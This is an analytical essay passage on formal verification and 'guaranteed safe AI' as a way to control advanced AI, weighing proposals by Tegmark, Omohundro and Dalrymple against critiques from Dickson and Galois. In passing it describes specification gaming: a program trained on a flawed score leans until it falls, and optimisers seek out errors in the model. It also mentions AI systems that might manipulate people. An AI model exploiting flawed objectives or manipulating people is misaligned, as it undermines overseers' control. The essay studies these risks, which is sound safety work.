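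He also tested the method in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, and a program trained on that score leaned until it fell over. In all three environments, quantilizers achieved better true performance than programs trained on the flawed scores. With the robot, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitating human players, but in a driving task and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. Pinball was also the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. The pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem's guarantee, which concerns the worst case, but that guarantee gives a designer little idea of how well a quantilizer will do on a typical task.

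### Permitting only well-understood states

A designer can also make the specification more cautious, so that *S*, the set of permitted behaviours, lies well inside *W*, the set that people want. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a specification conservative, meaning that satisfying it is sufficient but not necessary for safety.

If the tank's designers don't know whether it will hold water or petrol, they can assume petrol and switch at a reading of about 700 litres, which corresponds to 930 litres of petrol. The tank is then safe with either liquid, but about a quarter of it stays empty whenever it holds water. Restrictions like this add up. Suppose a delivery drone may fly only when ten conditions, such as limits on wind and temperature and a minimum level of satellite reception, all hold. If each holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the drone can fly about 60% of the time.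 With twenty such conditions, it can fly only 36% of the time. The operator then has a commercial reason to relax the conditions, perhaps without repeating the analysis behind them.

Against an adversary, a list of what is permitted works better than a list of what is forbidden, because a new attack fails unless somebody has already allowed it. The Django specification became stronger this way when its builders withdrew the program's permission to read the database's counts. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme proposal, an AI system with no incentive to influence or learn about the outside world, but such a system could do very little of what people want from AI.

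We understand a state well only in the respects that the specification describes. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, from a series of essays on software verification, gives the example of an encryption device that produces the correct output for every input. Paul Kocher discovered that an attacker could work out secret keys from how long such devices took or how much power they used. No restriction on outputs would have prevented this, because every output was already correct.

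### The case for guaranteed safe AI

A few variables are enough to describe the tank, and its designers can list nearly everything that might happen to it. No designer can list all the conditions a general-purpose AI system might encounter, and researchers disagree about whether proofs can protect people in those conditions.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of AI systems more capable than people. A proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check. People can therefore let an untrusted AI system write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, then check the proof with a small program they trust. In their plan, chips, drones, laboratory machines and other important hardware would not operate without a valid proof. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would have to get past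 such a check at the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drone. People, with help from AI, would still write the specifications.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they would use networks to discover a method and then have software turn it into ordinary code, which would come with the proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. An automated tool extracted the algorithm from a network that had learnt to add numbers and rewrote it in Python. The team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those the network wasn't trained on.

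Dalrymple and colleagues make a more general proposal. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

They argue that this approach can handle an uncertain world. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the specification holds in reality with a probability of at least

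(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. If ε is one in a million, it is 99.9% for 1,000 steps. Where probabilities aren't available, as with human behaviour, the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must cover all of them.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They reason that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They compare AI with bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within ten years when built in the 1870s, before better theory reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

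A formal model makes explicit only the assumptions its authors noticed. The argument about dangerous plans is weaker because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof requires a model that is accurate for everything the system might do.

The formula also needs care when the system searches for its plans. If the model is wrong in one situation in a thousand, a planner that looks for the most profitable plan the model classifies as safe may end up in those situations far more often than that. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that under strong optimisation a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable. They also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. This removes the pressure from the specification itself, but not from any other goal the system pursues.

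### The case against

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

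Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need data about the body's initial state, and a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. He also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them, which would help, but somebody would still have to check that the sensors work as described.

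A commenter on Dickson's post calls parts of it a straw man, because the proposals include narrower properties, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That property avoids Dickson's objection and is much more realistic, since software can compare each order with a list. But the list is a weak specification, because an adversary who knows it can look for a harmful sequence that isn't on it. A conservative version would make only sequences that experts have already approved, which would limit research on new ones.

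*Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, objects to a different part of the plan. It distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying the compiler GCC would be merely expensive because people know what a compiler should do, while verifying a web browser would be difficult because nobody can say precisely what a browser is. The most useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about, with a clear boundary around the system. Designers and users also tend to agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, but the paper describes them as a tiny and unrepresentative group.

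The PDF file format has proved hard to specify formally, even though it has a published standard and many working readers. People blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in a slightly different way. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection of real PDFs as either good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification matched neither what existing readers do nor what the team thought they should do. The author expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. This pessimism is more credible because Galois has a commercial interest in the spread of verification.

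The argument is strongest against complete specifications. Nobody can prove that a PDF reader displays every file correctly, but one could prove that it never writes outside its own memory, whatever the file contains. The author gives a similar example, Rust's guarantee against memory errors. Whether partial properties like this are enough depends on the harm people want to prevent. They would stop many break-ins, but not harmful advice from an AI system running on sound software.

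### Replies and developments since 2024

Supporters say they promise less than critics claim. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, notes that the specification may contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. This answers one of Dickson's points, but a limit on the probability of harm still requires an accurate model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favours a mixture of approaches, but that many papers claim too much for it.

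In early 2025, supporters answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. They present the approach as useful for AI systems that could be unsafe to talk to directly because they might manipulate people. A critic commenting under the post asked how anyone could build a model that safely covers all of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work such systems could do if they were limited to tasks with formal specifications. These seem to be the right questions, because a model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be safe but would rule out almost all useful conversation.

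The guarantee in the Simplex architecture depends on assumptions, and a run-time monitor detects when one of them fails. In another comment on the same post, a critic welcomes run-time monitoring but wrongly says that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Another commenter doubts most of the plan but thinks that AI could greatly improve the security of ordinary software.

Later developments partly support each side. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon produce proofs at scale, and the provers of 2026 largely do. But they also wrote that even the most powerful AI couldn't fake safety by proving a false theorem, and the false Collatz disproof showed that a faulty checker can accept a false theorem. As Galois expected, specifications have improved more slowly than proofs. In the studies by Ma and colleagues, models verified most programs but often wrote specifications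 that covered only part of the task.

Some researchers try to get the missing information from users a little at a time. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several programs for a request and looks for inputs that give different outputs. Asked to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program might keep a single 2 and another might delete both. TiCoder shows the user a possible result and asks whether it is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. This approach comes close to what Galois asks for, a specification that is useful immediately and takes little effort to write, but it can't reveal a requirement that all the candidate programs miss in the same way.

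Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, not just practical. One argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. This is weak evidence about practice, because engineers routinely check chip designs with solvers for NP-complete problems. It is also less relevant to proposals in which one system writes the proof and a much simpler one checks it.

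*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* takes a middle position, describing verification as a ratchet. When people discover a missing property, such as the need for encryption to take the same time for every key, they add it and prove it, and that fault can't return as long as they maintain the proof. This describes the history of verified software well. But people add the property only after somebody notices a failure, so the approach suits harm that people can survive and repair, which isn't the kind that Tegmark and Omohundro mainly worry about.

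### What evidence would change minds

Sceptics should take notice if a physical system, operating in surroundings its designers didn't control, kept its failure rate below a limit they had derived from a world model and published in advance. To support a limit of one failure per million hours at the usual 95% confidence level, the system would need about three million hours without a failure, which 1,000 machines running day and night could accumulate in four months. People outside the project would also have to attack it, because ordinary operation gives little evidence of how it would withstand adversaries.

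Galois's argument would be much weaker if competing web browser makers agreed on a formal specification and still used it several versions later. A specification used only by the people who wrote it would be little evidence against the argument, since Galois produced one for PDF.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI should lose confidence if a system caused harm that its model had ruled out, after independent experts had found nothing missing from the model. They should also lose confidence if proofs came to take almost no effort to produce and, some years later, people were still mainly verifying compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels.
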